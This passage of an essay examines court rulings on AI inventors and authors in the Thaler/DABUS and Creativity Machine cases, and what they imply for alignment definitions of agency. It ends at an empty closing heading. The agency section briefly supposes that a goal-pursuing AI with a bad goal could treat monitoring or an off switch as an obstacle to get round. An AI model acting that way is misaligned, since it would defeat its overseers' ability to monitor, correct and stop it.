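# What court rulings on AI inventors and authors imply for defining AI agency

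## What patents, copyright and alignment research each ask about AI systems

A patent is a legal right over an invention, and copyright is a legal right over a work such as a book, a picture or a piece of software. Both rights begin with a person, the inventor or the author. Since 2018 the computer scientist Stephen Thaler has challenged this with applications around the world that credit an AI system instead, and offices and courts have had to decide what an inventor or an author is. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people want, have proposed formal definitions of agency, which is roughly a system's capacity to steer outcomes toward a goal. Inventing looks like a clear case of steering toward a goal, but whether the rulings can settle if AI systems are agents depends on what the courts and the researchers are each asking.

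### What the rights protect, and where they begin

A patent lets its owner stop other people from making, using or selling an invention, generally for 20 years. WIPO's *What is intellectual property?* (2020), a booklet from the United Nations agency for intellectual property, describes a bargain in which the owner gets this exclusive right in exchange for publishing the invention in enough detail for someone with average knowledge of the field to reproduce it. Once the term ends, anyone may use the invention. To qualify, an invention must be useful and new, and it must involve an inventive step, meaning that someone with average knowledge of the field could not simply have deduced it. A patent applies only in the country or region that grants it, and getting one requires applying to a patent office, which examines the application.

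Copyright protects the way an idea is expressed but leaves the idea free for others to use. An engineer who describes a new engine in a book has copyright in the text and drawings, but needs a patent to stop others from building the engine. *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a ruling by the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, summarizes the American rules. Copyright begins as soon as the work exists, though an American author generally has to register it before suing someone for copying. It usually lasts for the author's life plus 70 years.

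The definition of an inventor varies by country. Under the UK's Patents Act 1977, the inventor is the "actual deviser" of the invention, which British judges take to mean the natural person (a human being, not a company) who came up with the inventive concept. In American law, the inventor is the person who conceived the invention, which means forming in the mind a definite and permanent idea of the complete, working invention. Conception is distinct from reduction to practice, which is building or carrying out the invention, or describing it fully in a patent application. A technician who builds a prototype from somebody else's finished design has reduced the invention to practice but has not invented anything. The US Copyright Act does not define "author." The Copyright Office applies a human authorship requirement, formally adopted in 1973, under which copyright protects a work only if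 a human being created its expression.

Patent law requires the inventor to be named because anyone else's claim to the patent derives from that person. Under section 7 of the British Act, a patent can go to the inventor, to someone already entitled to the invention when it was made (typically an employer), or to a successor of either, "and to no other person". An applicant who is not the inventor must therefore tell the patent office whom they believe the inventor to be and how they acquired the right from that person. The UK Supreme Court's *Thaler v Comptroller-General of Patents, Designs and Trade Marks* (2023) calls this a relatively low bar, since the office lacks the resources to investigate every claim, but an applicant who fails to meet it loses the application. Making the name public also gives outsiders a chance to object. Copyright similarly belongs first to the author, who can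 then sign it over to someone else.

Some countries are less strict about patents. According to The Artificial Inventor Project, the group behind Thaler's applications, Israel and Austria do not require applicants to disclose an inventor, and Cyprus and Monaco have reported that they accept companies as inventors.

### Thaler's test cases

Thaler filed his first two applications at the UK Intellectual Property Office in the autumn of 2018. One was for a food or drink container with a fractal wall of even thickness, folded so that each pit on the inside is a bulge on the outside. The bulges of one container fit the pits of another, so several can lock together, and the shape is also supposed to improve grip and heat transfer. The other was for a light beacon that pulses about four times a second in a gappy, fractal rhythm, meant to attract attention in an emergency even among other lights.

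Both forms stated that Thaler was not the inventor, and neither named anyone else. The British office can assess whether an invention is new and non-obvious before considering formalities such as inventorship. The Artificial Inventor Project reports that both applications passed this preliminary check. In July 2019 Thaler told the office that the inventor was DABUS (Device for the Autonomous Bootstrapping of Unified Sentience), an AI system he had built, and that the patents should go to him because he owned it. The project later filed in 18 jurisdictions, most of which have so far refused.

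The copyright case concerns a picture, "A Recent Entrance to Paradise", and a Thaler system named the Creativity Machine. On the registration form, Thaler listed the machine as author and himself as claimant, and described the work as "Created autonomously by machine". *Appellant's Opening Brief*, by Thaler's lawyers Abbott and Lamoureux (2024), dates the form to November 2018, while the D.C. Circuit dates it to May 2019. The Copyright Office refused to register the work, the courts upheld the refusal, and the US Supreme Court declined to hear the case, according to *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, a note by the law firm Knobbe Martens.

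Thaler and his collaborators provided the account of how these machines work. His company, Imagination Engines, describes the Creativity Machine as at least two neural networks, which are programs made of many simple connected units that learn from data. One network, the generator, produces candidate ideas when noise disturbs it. Another, the critic, rates each candidate for novelty, usefulness or some other merit, and its feedback steers the generator toward better ones. In a 1996 design exercise, the machine modified the toothbrush, a centuries-old invention, by varying the number, grouping, angle and stiffness of the bristles.

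DABUS is sometimes described in the same way. *World first patent applications filed for inventions generated solely by artificial intelligence* (Butler, 2019), the University of Surrey's announcement of the patent filings, describes many networks generating ideas while a second system of networks detects the ideas' consequences and reinforces the promising ones. Imagination Engines, however, says that in DABUS "one cannot point to any generative or critic nets". The system starts as a swarm of separate networks, each holding some related memories, and controlled disturbances make them connect and disconnect. A chain of linked networks represents a compound idea, and it tends to connect with other chains that represent the idea's consequences. When a chain takes in one of certain "hot button" networks, the system releases a simulated reward that strengthens the chain or a penalty that weakens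 it. The company again uses the toothbrush as its example, this time invented from scratch. The idea of hog whiskers embedded in a bamboo stalk leads to scraping teeth, removing food, limiting bacteria and avoiding decay. On this account, DABUS still generates and rates ideas, but it does both within a single set of interconnected networks.

Thaler also says that very little of the result came from him. The High Court's *Stephen Thaler v The Comptroller-General of Patents, Designs and Trade Marks* (2025) quotes his statement to the UK office that DABUS had received only general training in the field, that nobody had created it to solve any particular problem, and that the machine itself identified the invention as novel. In an interview with Xie (2023), in *AI Inventorship*, he added that DABUS's training had halted while it produced new ideas, in what he called a "free-run period". Some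 of this is open to challenge, since whoever decides which networks are the hot buttons presumably influences what the system produces. But the UK Supreme Court pointed out that the patent office could not question Thaler's factual claims, and nobody in those proceedings investigated whether DABUS had in fact generated the inventions.

### Status, contribution and ownership

These cases involve three questions that are easily confused: who can be an inventor or author at all (status), who did the work that earns the title (contribution), and who owns the resulting right (ownership).

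An employed chemist who devises a new drug routinely has the status of inventor while the employer owns the patent. The D.C. Circuit notes that married women in nineteenth-century America wrote works that qualified for copyright while the law forbade them to own the copyrights, so they had status and contribution without ownership. Under the work-made-for-hire rule, American copyright law treats an employer as the author of what its staff create. A company can therefore have both the status of author and the copyright even though its employees did all the writing.

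Thaler's patent applications combine the answers differently. On contribution, The Artificial Inventor Project maintains that DABUS would have been the sole inventor had it been a natural person, at least under US and UK law. On status, it asked patent offices to list DABUS as the inventor. But it claims no rights for the machine. Ownership was to go to Thaler by accession, the property rule that gives the owner of a tree its fruit.

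Abbott and Lamoureux made a similar property argument for the picture. As fallbacks, they argued that Thaler himself was the author, either because the picture was a work made for hire or because he ultimately controlled its creation. I think the work-for-hire fallback is revealing because, like any such rule, it would make Thaler the author without changing his account of what the machine did.

A court can therefore reject Thaler's application without deciding who contributed what. If only a natural person can be an inventor, how the container came about doesn't matter. Evidence about the system becomes relevant when a court asks who did the work, because it then has to compare what the system did with what a human did.

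### What alignment researchers mean by agency

Alignment researchers want to predict what an AI system will do, not decide who owns the rights to its output. Many of the harms they fear come from systems that pursue goals.

Before they depend on an AI system, alignment researchers want to know whether it will find new ways to reach its goal when circumstances change. Watching it succeed is not enough to tell. A live mouse and a clockwork mouse that always turns left will both reach cheese at the end of the left branch of a forked passage. If someone moves the cheese to the right branch, only the live mouse follows it. If that branch is then blocked, the live mouse looks for a way round, while the clockwork mouse still turns left. Such persistence is welcome in an AI system with a good goal, but a system with a bad goal could treat monitoring or an off switch as another obstacle to get round.

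Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, define agency as a system's capacity to steer outcomes toward a goal. They set four conditions: the system has a boundary that separates it from its surroundings, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts what it does to pursue that goal. The live mouse clearly meets all four. The clockwork mouse has a boundary, and once wound up it arguably moves itself, but its turn never depends on where the cheese is. Abel and colleagues' own example, a thermostat, is harder to classify, and they argue that whether a system has agency always depends on choices the observer makes beforehand.

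Goal-directedness is the degree to which the pursuit of some goal explains a system's behaviour. The description "it is after the cheese" predicts a live mouse's turns wherever the cheese is. For a clockwork mouse, "it turns left" is a better predictor. But a determined observer can find a goal in anything. Abel and colleagues remark that one can credit a rock with the goal of rolling down a hill. A useful definition has to separate such descriptions from informative ones.

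A policy is a rule that specifies what a system does in each situation, or how likely it is to take each action. The live mouse's policy might be to follow the smell of cheese nine times out of ten and wander otherwise. A utility function gives each outcome a number for how much the system prefers it, such as 1 for eating the cheese and 0 for going hungry. If the smell suggests a three-in-four chance that the cheese is on the left, going left is worth 0.75 on average and going right 0.25, so a mouse that maximises this function goes left. Observers have to infer the utility function, if there is one, from behaviour, and more than one function can fit the same behaviour. For example, a function that gives every outcome zero fits anything the mouse does, because no choice is worse than another.

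A causal model is a diagram of variables and arrows, with rules for working out what would change if someone set one variable by hand. Here the variables could be where the cheese is, which way the mouse turns, and whether it eats. For both mice, arrows run from the cheese and the turn to whether the mouse eats. Only the live mouse has an arrow from the cheese to the turn. Carrying the mouse into the right branch by hand may change whether it eats, but does not move the cheese.

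An agent intends an outcome when it chooses an action in order to bring that outcome about, and any other effects of the action are side effects. Suppose a floorboard in the left branch squeaks, and the mouse knows it. The mouse would still go left if the board were mended, but it would have no reason to if the cheese were gone. It therefore intends to get the cheese, and the squeak is a side effect. American copyright law also uses the word, since a joint work requires authors who intend to merge their contributions into a single whole, but it is not obvious that "intend" means the same thing in the statute as in the mouse example.

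These definitions don't require the agent to be human. A court that refuses to call DABUS an inventor may have looked for something like agency and found it missing, or it may have relied on some other property of the machine. Or its reasoning may not depend on the machine's properties at all, in which case it would apply equally to a thermostat and to the most capable AI system anyone could build.

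## The view that the rulings decide legal status, not agency

Several judges in Thaler's patent cases said they were not ruling on what machines can do. Lord Justice Birss opened his judgment in the Court of Appeal's *Thaler v Comptroller* (2021) by saying that the case was mostly about how the patent office should process applications, although it appeared to be about whether AI can make inventions. He blamed the confusion on "advocacy being distracted by glamour".

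On this reading, refusing to list DABUS as an inventor is like refusing to let a ten-year-old vote, which depends on the child's age and shows nothing about how well the child understands politics. If a court would have refused DABUS whether or not it pursues goals, the refusal is not evidence about whether it does. The argument would fail, though, if any essential step in the court's reasoning relied on what DABUS did or could do.

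### The British judgment

The UK Supreme Court's unanimous decision of 20 December 2023 addressed only what the Patents Act 1977 already meant and whether Thaler's forms complied with it. Lord Kitchin, who wrote the decision, set aside whether advances that AI systems generate on their own should be patentable and whether the word "inventor" ought to cover such systems, as policy questions about what a patent system is for.

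The Comptroller, who heads the patent office, accepted for the purposes of the case that DABUS had generated the container and the beacon autonomously. In the Court of Appeal, the Comptroller's barrister had gone further and did not dispute that DABUS was the "actual deviser", which is the Act's definition of an inventor. He argued that DABUS still wasn't an inventor because the law required inventors to be persons. Thaler therefore lost even though everyone assumed that his account of how the inventions came about was true.

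The court first had to decide who can be an inventor. Section 7(3), which contains the "actual deviser" definition, does not mention persons or humans. Lord Kitchin concluded that an inventor must be a person partly from ordinary English, taking a deviser to be "a person who devises a new and non-obvious product or process". He also relied on the surrounding provisions. Section 7 gives the inventor the primary right to the patent, and only a person can own one. Section 13 gives the inventor a right to be named in the patent, and requires an applicant to identify the "person or persons" they believe to be the inventor.

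A company is also a person in law, so Lord Kitchin excluded companies too by citing a 2007 case in which Lord Hoffmann had called the inventor a natural person. That case was a dispute over who was entitled to a patent. Lord Hoffmann took the word "actual" to distinguish the real deviser from a pretended one, and none of the candidates was a machine.

Because DABUS could not be an inventor, no one could claim a patent through it. Lord Kitchin treated section 7's list of who may receive a patent as exhaustive. Thaler argued that he qualified through accession, as the owner of DABUS, and that he had been the first to possess the inventions.

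Lord Kitchin found two faults in this argument. First, it needed an inventor at the start of the chain, and there wasn't one. Second, accession concerns tangible things that come from other tangible things, but DABUS had produced concepts for devices and methods. Thaler wanted the right to apply for patents on those concepts. The Act gives that right to particular people, and owning a machine did not make him one of them. The same reasoning would defeat a claim by the owner of a far more capable machine.

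The remaining issue was the forms Thaler had filed. Section 13 allows for an honest mistake about which person was the inventor, but that didn't cover Thaler, who had named no person at all. His claim to the patents also rested on an ownership argument that was legally wrong. The office was therefore entitled to treat the applications as withdrawn.

Two years earlier, Birss had agreed with the other judges in the Court of Appeal that an inventor must be a person and that a machine isn't one. But he disagreed with them about section 13 and would have let the applications proceed. He thought that the section required only an honest statement of belief, which Thaler had supplied, and that the office did not need to satisfy itself that his claim to the patents was sound. He saw no obstacle in the fact that a machine had created the inventions.

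Birss also discussed the history, which neither side had raised. The Statute of Monopolies of 1623 allowed patents only for the "true and first inventor", and lawyers understood the phrase to include whoever first imported an invention into the realm. A merchant who brought home a foreign loom could count as its inventor without having devised anything. As far as Birss knew, the "actual deviser" entered British law only in 1949. Lord Kitchin found it unnecessary to discuss this history. Still, it shows that being an inventor in law did not always depend on devising the invention, which makes it less surprising that an AI system could now devise an invention without being its legal inventor.

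Perhaps the best evidence for the status reading is a remark that Lord Kitchin made in passing. Thaler had never claimed in Britain to be the inventor and to have used DABUS as a highly sophisticated tool. Lord Kitchin wrote that if he had, the outcome "might well have been different". The machine and everything it did would have been the same. One can object that the two claims describe different events, one with a human inventor and one without. But the office does not ordinarily investigate such claims, so the result would have changed because Thaler wrote something different on the form.

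### Japan and the right that needs a human inventor

Japanese judges reached the same conclusion under a statute with a different structure. Thaler's application there named the inventor as "DABUS, the artificial intelligence that autonomously made the present invention". In July 2021 the Japan Patent Office ordered him to name a natural person instead, and it dismissed the application when he declined. The Tokyo District Court upheld the dismissal in 2024, and Japan's Intellectual Property High Court (2025) did the same on 30 January 2025.

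The Patent Act creates both the patent and the earlier right to be granted one. The High Court's judges wrote that a patent is not a "heaven-sent natural right", so the earlier right exists only if a provision creates it and gives it to somebody. The judges found two provisions that do this. Article 29 gives the right to a "person that invents an invention", which they took to mean someone capable of holding rights. Article 35 lets an employer take the right instead, but only when the inventor is an employee, and employees are natural persons. No provision creates a right when a machine invents something, so there was no right to a patent on the DABUS inventions for Thaler to own.

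The Act's wording on names supported this. Japanese legal forms use *shimei* for a human's full name and *meishō* for a company's name. Applicants and patent owners can give either, but inventors can give only a *shimei*.

Thaler replied that nothing in the Act excluded AI inventions. The judges answered that a right which exists only by statute can't arise merely because the statute doesn't rule it out. He also made his accession argument under the Japanese Civil Code's rules on the fruits of property, and it failed for much the same reason as in Britain.

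The judges had two opportunities to say something about the machine. The first was its autonomy, but they noted that nobody disputed this, and they used Thaler's term "AI invention" only for convenience. The second was the government's argument that what an AI system produces isn't an invention. The Act defines an invention as a highly advanced creation of technical ideas that uses the laws of nature, and in the government's view such a creation presupposes human intellectual activity. Accepting this would have required the court to rule on what is missing when a machine does the work. The court held that it did not need to decide the point, because the Act contains no procedure for patenting a machine's output even if that output can be an invention.

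The judges remarked that until recently AI had not been able to make an "invention" autonomously, which suggests they thought it now could. They still upheld the refusal. In their view, the legislature should decide whether AI inventions deserve patents, as a matter of industrial policy, and would have to consider, for instance, whether such patents should carry the usual 20 years of exclusive rights. They cited a government committee's 2016 concern that AI systems could generate far more than humans can, leaving the systems' owners with a monopoly over vast amounts of knowledge. Okumura (2025), in *No AI Inventors*, observes that the High Court put more weight on legislative policy than the District Court had.

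Thaler also warned that the rule would lead applicants to name humans who had not invented anything. The judges treated this as a possible defect in the law, which was again a matter for the legislature. If he is right, patent registers are also poor evidence of what AI systems can do, because the inventions that machines contributed most to would appear under human names.

On 4 March 2026 Japan's Supreme Court dismissed Thaler's final appeal. The High Court's judgment is now final and binding, according to SOFTIC, Japan's Software Information Center.

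### The United States and Europe

The most explicit statement of the status reading is probably Judge Stark's opinion in *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), a ruling by the Federal Circuit, the American appeals court that hears patent cases. He wrote that the court needed only the statute's definition of an inventor. It did not need to "ponder these metaphysical matters", he said, although the case might seem to call for an inquiry into the nature of invention or the rights of AI systems.

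Since 2011 the US Patent Act has defined an inventor as the "individual", or the "individuals" for a joint invention, who invented or discovered its subject matter. The Act doesn't define "individual", but the Supreme Court had held in 2012, in a case about another statute, that the word means a human being unless Congress has indicated otherwise. Judge Stark found no such indication. The Act uses "himself" and "herself" for an individual but not "itself", and a general statute on how to read federal laws lists individuals separately from companies and other artificial bodies.

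Thaler noted that the word "whoever" covers companies as well as people in some sections of the Act. A company can infringe a patent, for example. The court replied that this shows nothing about who can be an inventor.

As in Britain and Japan, nobody tested the facts. The court acknowledged in a footnote that inventorship involves questions of fact, but the American patent office had not challenged Thaler's claim that he had contributed nothing to the conception of either invention.

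One sentence in the ruling comes close to a finding about the machine. American inventors have to declare that they believe themselves to be the original inventor, and Thaler had submitted this statement on DABUS's behalf. Judge Stark wrote that the court was not deciding whether an AI system can form beliefs, but that nothing in the record showed that one can. This is a comment on missing evidence, and the ruling would stand without it because the word "individual" already settles the case. But it hints at another possible ground for excluding DABUS, which is that it cannot form beliefs.

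The court also relied on its earlier decisions that companies and sovereign states can't be inventors. Those decisions make it hard to equate "not an inventor" with "not an agent". A company has a boundary, acts on its own account, pursues profit and changes course when the market does, so it arguably meets all four of Abel and colleagues' conditions for agency. It still can't be an inventor under American law, and the court said that its reasoning in those cases had not depended on a company being just a collection of people.

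The European Patent Office grants patents under a treaty, the European Patent Convention. Its Legal Board of Appeal accepted more of Thaler's argument but still ruled against him in *J 0008/20 (Designation of inventor/DABUS)* (2021). The board stated that the proceedings did not concern whether an AI system can develop an invention without human direction.

Thaler's main request was for the office to accept DABUS as the named inventor. The board refused because an inventor under the convention must have legal capacity, meaning the ability to hold rights. It cited dictionaries that define an inventor as a person, and the convention's rule that the right to a patent belongs to the inventor or the inventor's successor. It also considered why applicants have to name an inventor, which is mainly to protect the inventor's rights, to help inventors claim any compensation that national law gives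 them, and to establish who is entitled to apply. Naming something that cannot hold rights doesn't serve any of these purposes.

Thaler's fallback was to name no inventor and claim the patent as the owner and creator of DABUS. The board agreed with him that the duty to name an inventor arguably doesn't apply when no human inventor exists. But an applicant who isn't the inventor must still state where their right comes from, and the convention requires it to come from an inventor, through either employment or succession. Thaler had described himself as DABUS's employer on an early form and as its successor in title on a corrected one, but owning the machine made him neither.

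The board then conceded that an invention made by an AI system may well be patentable in itself, because how an invention came about apparently "plays no role in the European patent system". A court hostile to the idea of machine invention would have no reason to concede this. If such inventions are patentable, some would qualify for a patent to which nobody has the right. The board left it to lawmakers to decide whether this is a real problem.

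### Canada and other jurisdictions

Canada's Patent Appeal Board went further in *Thaler, Stephen L. (Re)* (2025), where it stated as background that the container and the beacon "were devised by" DABUS. The Board had no reason to test this, since only the meaning of "inventor" was at issue. It recommended refusing the application because an inventor must be a natural person, and the Commissioner of Patents refused it on 5 June 2025.

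The Canadian statute doesn't define "inventor", so the board turned to dictionaries. One dictionary defines an inventor as "one who devises" something new, and the board took "one" to mean a person. Thaler's side answered that words change, as "computer" once meant a human being who did calculations. The board accepted that "computer" had changed but found no evidence that "inventor" had. According to Mondaq's *AI Inventor Coming to Canada*, the board also thought that including AI would be a "radical departure" from the legislation's intended meaning. *DABUS Down, Not Done* (2025) reports that Thaler appealed to the Federal Court on 5 December 2025, arguing that the board had misinterpreted the statute.

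The position is much the same in other countries. AI Law Wiki's *Thaler v. Vidal* lists South Korea among the countries that have rejected AI inventorship, and *Mapping the global borderlines of AI-assisted inventions* (Singh, Sareen and Joshi) lists India among those whose law requires a natural person. New Zealand and Taiwan have also refused Thaler's applications. Further appeals may have changed the status of some of the older cases.

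| Jurisdiction | Ground | Ruling and status |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | "Inventor" means a natural person, according to the Canadian Patent Office | Refused in June 2025; Thaler appealed to the Federal Court, and Mondaq expected a ruling in 2026 |
| South Korea | An inventor must be a natural person | The Seoul High Court upheld the refusal in 2024 |
| New Zealand | The "actual deviser", the same definition as in Britain, must be a natural person | The country's High Court upheld the refusal in 2023 |
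| India | An inventor must be a natural person, according to Singh and colleagues | This is the general rule as of September 2026, not a ruling on DABUS |
| Taiwan | An inventor must be a natural person | The Intellectual Property and Commercial Court upheld the refusal in 2021 |

According to Mondaq's *Canadian Patent Appeal Board Says AI Cannot Be an Inventor*, the exceptions are Australia, where an appeal court overturned an initial acceptance of DABUS, and South Africa, which granted a patent, apparently only because it does not substantively examine applications.

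If each tribunal was interpreting its own statute, and either assumed the facts about DABUS or did not examine them, then ten refusals are no more informative about DABUS than one. The refusals are not repeated tests of the machine, so their number does not strengthen the case that machines can't invent.

### "It did not devise any relevant invention"

Paragraph 73 of the British judgment is harder to reconcile with this view. Lord Kitchin wrote there that DABUS is not a person, "and it did not devise any relevant invention". The first part concerns legal status, but the second looks like a statement about what the machine did. If so, Britain's highest court has found that DABUS didn't invent anything.

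This would be a very odd finding of fact, since the courts were assuming that Thaler's untested account was correct. Lord Kitchin had written that, on that assumption, DABUS generated the technical advances "on its own". A finding that it had not would contradict the premise of the appeal.

His choice of words suggests another explanation. In paragraph 56 he said he was deliberately writing "technical advance" instead of "invention", and "create" or "generate" instead of "devise" or "invent", so as not to prejudge whether DABUS was an inventor. By paragraph 73 he had decided that it wasn't, so he could use the words he had avoided. He had defined a deviser as a person who devises, and he then said that "the invention" in the provision Thaler relied on necessarily means one devised by a person. In this vocabulary a machine can generate an entirely new container and still not devise an invention,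 because only a person can be a deviser.

This explanation makes the second part of the sentence redundant, and lawyers are generally reluctant to assume that a judge was repeating himself. It also doesn't match how other people in these cases used the verb "devise". The Canadian board applied it to DABUS outright, and the Comptroller's barrister had been willing to concede it. Lady Justice Elisabeth Laing, who was in the Court of Appeal's majority, wrote that "whether or not thinking machines were capable of devising inventions in 1977", Parliament did not have them in mind. Her remark makes sense only if a machine could conceivably devise something, and Lord Kitchin quoted it with approval only six paragraphs after the sentence at issue. So he may have meant that devising takes something more, such as a mind.

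But if he did, he never said what DABUS was missing. The only requirement he set for being a deviser was being a person, and he never compared what DABUS did with what a human deviser does. It is much more likely that the second part of the sentence follows from the first. "Devise", as he used it in paragraph 73, can't be true of any machine, however it behaves. Finding out whether DABUS steered its ideas toward a goal would require evidence about its networks and training, which Thaler never had to produce in these proceedings because nobody disputed his account.

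## The view that inventing and authoring require a mind

Lord Kitchin never explained what a machine would need to devise something, but American patent law seems to. Its standard definition says that conception happens "in the mind of the inventor". People who take these words literally can accept everything Thaler said about DABUS and still deny that it invented anything. Similarly, a river can grind a stone into the shape of a doorstop, but nobody has had the idea of a doorstop until a person thinks of propping a door open with the stone.

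If courts test for a mental act, and AI systems fail because they have no minds, then the refusals to recognize AI inventors and authors are about the machines themselves. The refusals might also bear on agency, since having ideas and intending things sound close to what alignment researchers look for. The law's treatment of physical work supports the view that inventing requires a mental act, since a technician who only builds somebody else's design is not an inventor.

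### Conception in the AZT case

American judges and the patent office still rely on the account of conception in the Federal Circuit's *Burroughs Wellcome Co. v. Barr Laboratories, Inc.* (1994), a ruling about the HIV drug AZT. Burroughs Wellcome owned six patents on AZT, which named five of its employees as the inventors. Two makers of generic drugs, Barr and Novopharm, wanted to sell copies and argued that scientists at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, were co-inventors. Barr said the government owned those scientists' share of the patents. Because Barr held a licence from the government, it would have been free to sell AZT if the argument had succeeded.

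The dispute depended on events in a few weeks of early 1985. After scientists identified the virus that causes AIDS in mid-1984, Burroughs Wellcome began screening compounds against two mouse viruses of the same family. Its chemist Janet Rideout picked AZT and several others on 29 October 1984, and AZT did well. By 6 February 1985 the company had drafted a British patent application for treating HIV patients with AZT, but it had no test of its own that used live HIV. It had just sent the NIH a sample labelled only "Compound S", and on 20 February Samuel Broder of the NIH called to say it was active against the human virus.

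Barr's president, Bruce Downey, described Burroughs Wellcome's position to BioWorld as "simply because you thought of it, that's good enough". In his view, until the NIH tested AZT, nobody had a reasonable basis for believing it would work. The judges sided with Burroughs Wellcome on five of the six patents, and in their reasoning they divided conception into several requirements.

An inventor needs a particular solution, not just a general goal or a research plan. Neither Burroughs Wellcome's goal of treating AIDS nor its plan to screen compounds and see what worked would have been enough for a patent. The team had a solution once it settled on AZT as the drug to give HIV patients.

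The idea must also be definite and permanent. Judges look at whether later experiments kept changing it, which would show that it had not been settled. If the NIH's results had led the team to try a different compound, the February draft would have recorded only a guess. But the tests were brief and changed nothing, and the doses in the draft matched those that the US drug regulator eventually approved.

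To be complete, the idea has to cover every feature of the claimed invention clearly enough that someone with ordinary skill could carry it out without extensive research. Chemists already knew AZT's structure and how to make it, and the draft explained how to turn it into a medicine and give it to patients. The court contrasted this with earlier cases in which researchers claimed the DNA for a human protein when they knew what it did but did not yet know its sequence, and so had not yet conceived it.

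Finally, the people claiming credit must actually have had the idea. The sixth patent covered using AZT to raise a patient's count of T-cells, the immune cells that HIV destroys. The trial judge thought a rise would obviously follow from stopping the virus. The appeal court sent this patent back for more evidence, because what an expert could have worked out doesn't show what these five people had thought of. Their draft described how HIV destroys T-cells, and their plan for the first patient study told doctors to count them. But Broder testified that before the study nobody knew whether T-cells could recover. An earlier drug, suramin, had shown some activity against HIV without any apparent recovery.

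An inventor does not have to expect success. The court held that the team's belief in AZT and its reasons for choosing it were irrelevant, so a hunch would have been enough. But the court accepted that a team that makes progress only by trial and error may have no conception until an experiment works, and then conceives the invention and reduces it to practice at the same time.

The NIH scientists therefore lost their claim to the five patents, even though the court refused to call them a mere "pair of hands". They had used their own patented cell line, and very few other people could have interpreted the results. Canada's Federal Court of Appeal considered the same invention in *Apotex Inc. v. Wellcome Foundation Ltd* (2000). It described an inventor as whoever first conceives an idea and gives it practical shape, and agreed that people who test an invention are not necessarily inventors.

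### The Patent Office's notice

The US Patent and Trademark Office now applies this doctrine directly to people who use AI. Its *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (28 November 2025) sets one standard for all inventions, whether or not anyone used AI to make them. It withdrew 2024 guidance that had applied the Pannu factors, the test for joint inventors, to people working with AI.

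If one person worked with an AI system, that person is the inventor only if they conceived the invention in the AZT sense, meaning they knew every element of what the patent claims clearly enough that only ordinary skill was needed to make it work. If several people were involved, the usual rules for joint inventors apply, regardless of the use of AI. Examiners should reject every claim in an application that lists an AI system as an inventor or co-inventor.

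Under the notice, conception depends on whether the inventor can describe the invention with particularity. An inventor who can't do so has no objective way to prove later that they had the complete picture in mind. If a chemist asks an AI system for an AIDS drug and can say only that she wanted something that works, she had only a goal. If she can describe the compound, the dose and the method of treatment, she has the kind of evidence that Burroughs Wellcome had. But she may be able to do this only because the AI system has just explained it to her, and the notice offers no way to tell whether she conceived the invention or learned it from the system. Examiners generally presume that the people named as inventors are the real ones.

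The USPTO compares AI systems to laboratory equipment, software and research databases. It says they "may provide services and generate ideas" but remain tools of the human who conceived the invention. The comparison to laboratory equipment is odd because such equipment does not generate ideas.

The cases that the notice cites for this point are about people. One held that inventors may use the "services, ideas, and aid of others" without making them co-inventors. In another, from 1853, the Supreme Court held that Samuel Morse was no less an inventor for having consulted people who knew the science. Morse's advisers had minds but got no share of the credit because they had not conceived his invention, so these cases cannot show that an AI system is incapable of conceiving one. The notice gives a different reason for excluding AI systems "regardless of their sophistication", which is that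 they are not natural persons.

### The Copyright Act and machines that "lack minds"

Copyright law offers the view more direct support. "Machines lack minds and do not intend anything," the D.C. Circuit wrote in March 2025, when it upheld the refusal to register Thaler's picture. To work out what the Copyright Act of 1976 means by "author", the judges went through seven features of the Act that in their view pointed to a human being:

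- The author is the first owner of the copyright, so an author has to be able to own property.
- The usual term of copyright depends on the author's lifespan, and the fixed terms that apply in other cases roughly match how long a human might live. Machines don't have lives in this sense.
- When an author dies, the right to cancel certain earlier transfers of the copyright goes to a surviving spouse, children or grandchildren.
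- The owner has to sign a document to transfer a copyright, and machines have neither signatures nor the legal capacity to give one.
- The Act protects unpublished works whatever the author's nationality or domicile, and a machine has neither.
- The authors of a joint work must intend to merge their contributions. The remark about minds comes here.
- When the Act mentions machines, it treats them as tools, with owners who maintain and repair them.

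Only the rule on joint works concerns minds, because it requires authors to intend to merge their contributions. The other rules concern ownership, death, inheritance, signatures, nationality and tools. The judges cited no evidence for their remark about minds. Thaler's case did not involve a joint work, since he had listed the Creativity Machine as the only author, and a sole author does not need that intention.

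The judges also wrote that none of these provisions sets a necessary condition for authorship. An author can be childless or have no domicile. They did hold that "humanity" is necessary, which they inferred from the Act as a whole. A mind alone does not seem to be enough. The court cited with approval an earlier ruling, about a monkey that had photographed itself, that an animal cannot be an author, and few people would deny that a monkey has a mind.

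The court's historical argument relied on how people understood machines in the 1970s. In 1978 a commission that Congress had set up to study new technology reported that a computer, like a camera or a typewriter, was an "inert instrument" that could do only what someone directed it to do. The court used this description to establish what Congress meant by "author" in 1976. For that purpose it matters only that people believed the description then, even though it is badly out of date for current AI systems.

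Thaler argued that the human authorship requirement would lead to less creative work. The D.C. Circuit (2025) replied that machines, including his, do not respond to economic incentives. This reply is closer to alignment researchers' idea of agency than the court's remark about minds, because a system that changed its behaviour when the rewards changed would seem to be pursuing something. Nobody had tested this claim in the case either. The court added briefly that humans might one day build creative non-humans that do respond to incentives, and mentioned Data, the *Star Trek* android whose intelligence is comparable to a human's. If authorship required only a mind, Data would presumably qualify, but the court left such cases to Congress and the Copyright Office.

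The court said little about people who use AI. Its ruling allows copyright in works made with AI's help if the author is a human being, such as the person who created, operated or used the system. The Copyright Office has registered some such works and refused others, including the AI-generated images in a comic book, *Zarya of the Dawn*. The court called disagreements about which of these works qualify "neither here nor there", because Thaler had claimed no human author.

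Thaler later argued, as a fallback, that he was the author himself. But he had repeatedly told the Copyright Office that the picture lacked traditional human authorship, and the trial judge held that he had given up the argument. He challenged that finding on appeal in a single sentence, which the appeals court considered too little to preserve the point. His work-made-for-hire argument failed on the merits, since even a work made for hire must start with a human creator. The court did not decide whether the US Constitution also requires human authors, because the Copyright Act settled the case.

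Thaler then asked the Supreme Court whether copyright can cover an AI system's output when no natural person made a direct, traditional authorial contribution. The Court refused to hear the case on 2 March 2026 and gave no reasons, as Bomboy (2026) reports in *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*. This leaves the D.C. Circuit's ruling in place without endorsing it. The Court could still take up the question in a later case, according to Morgan Lewis' *US Supreme Court Declines to Consider Whether AI Alone Can Create Copyrighted Works* (2026).

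### Proving a mental act from the outside

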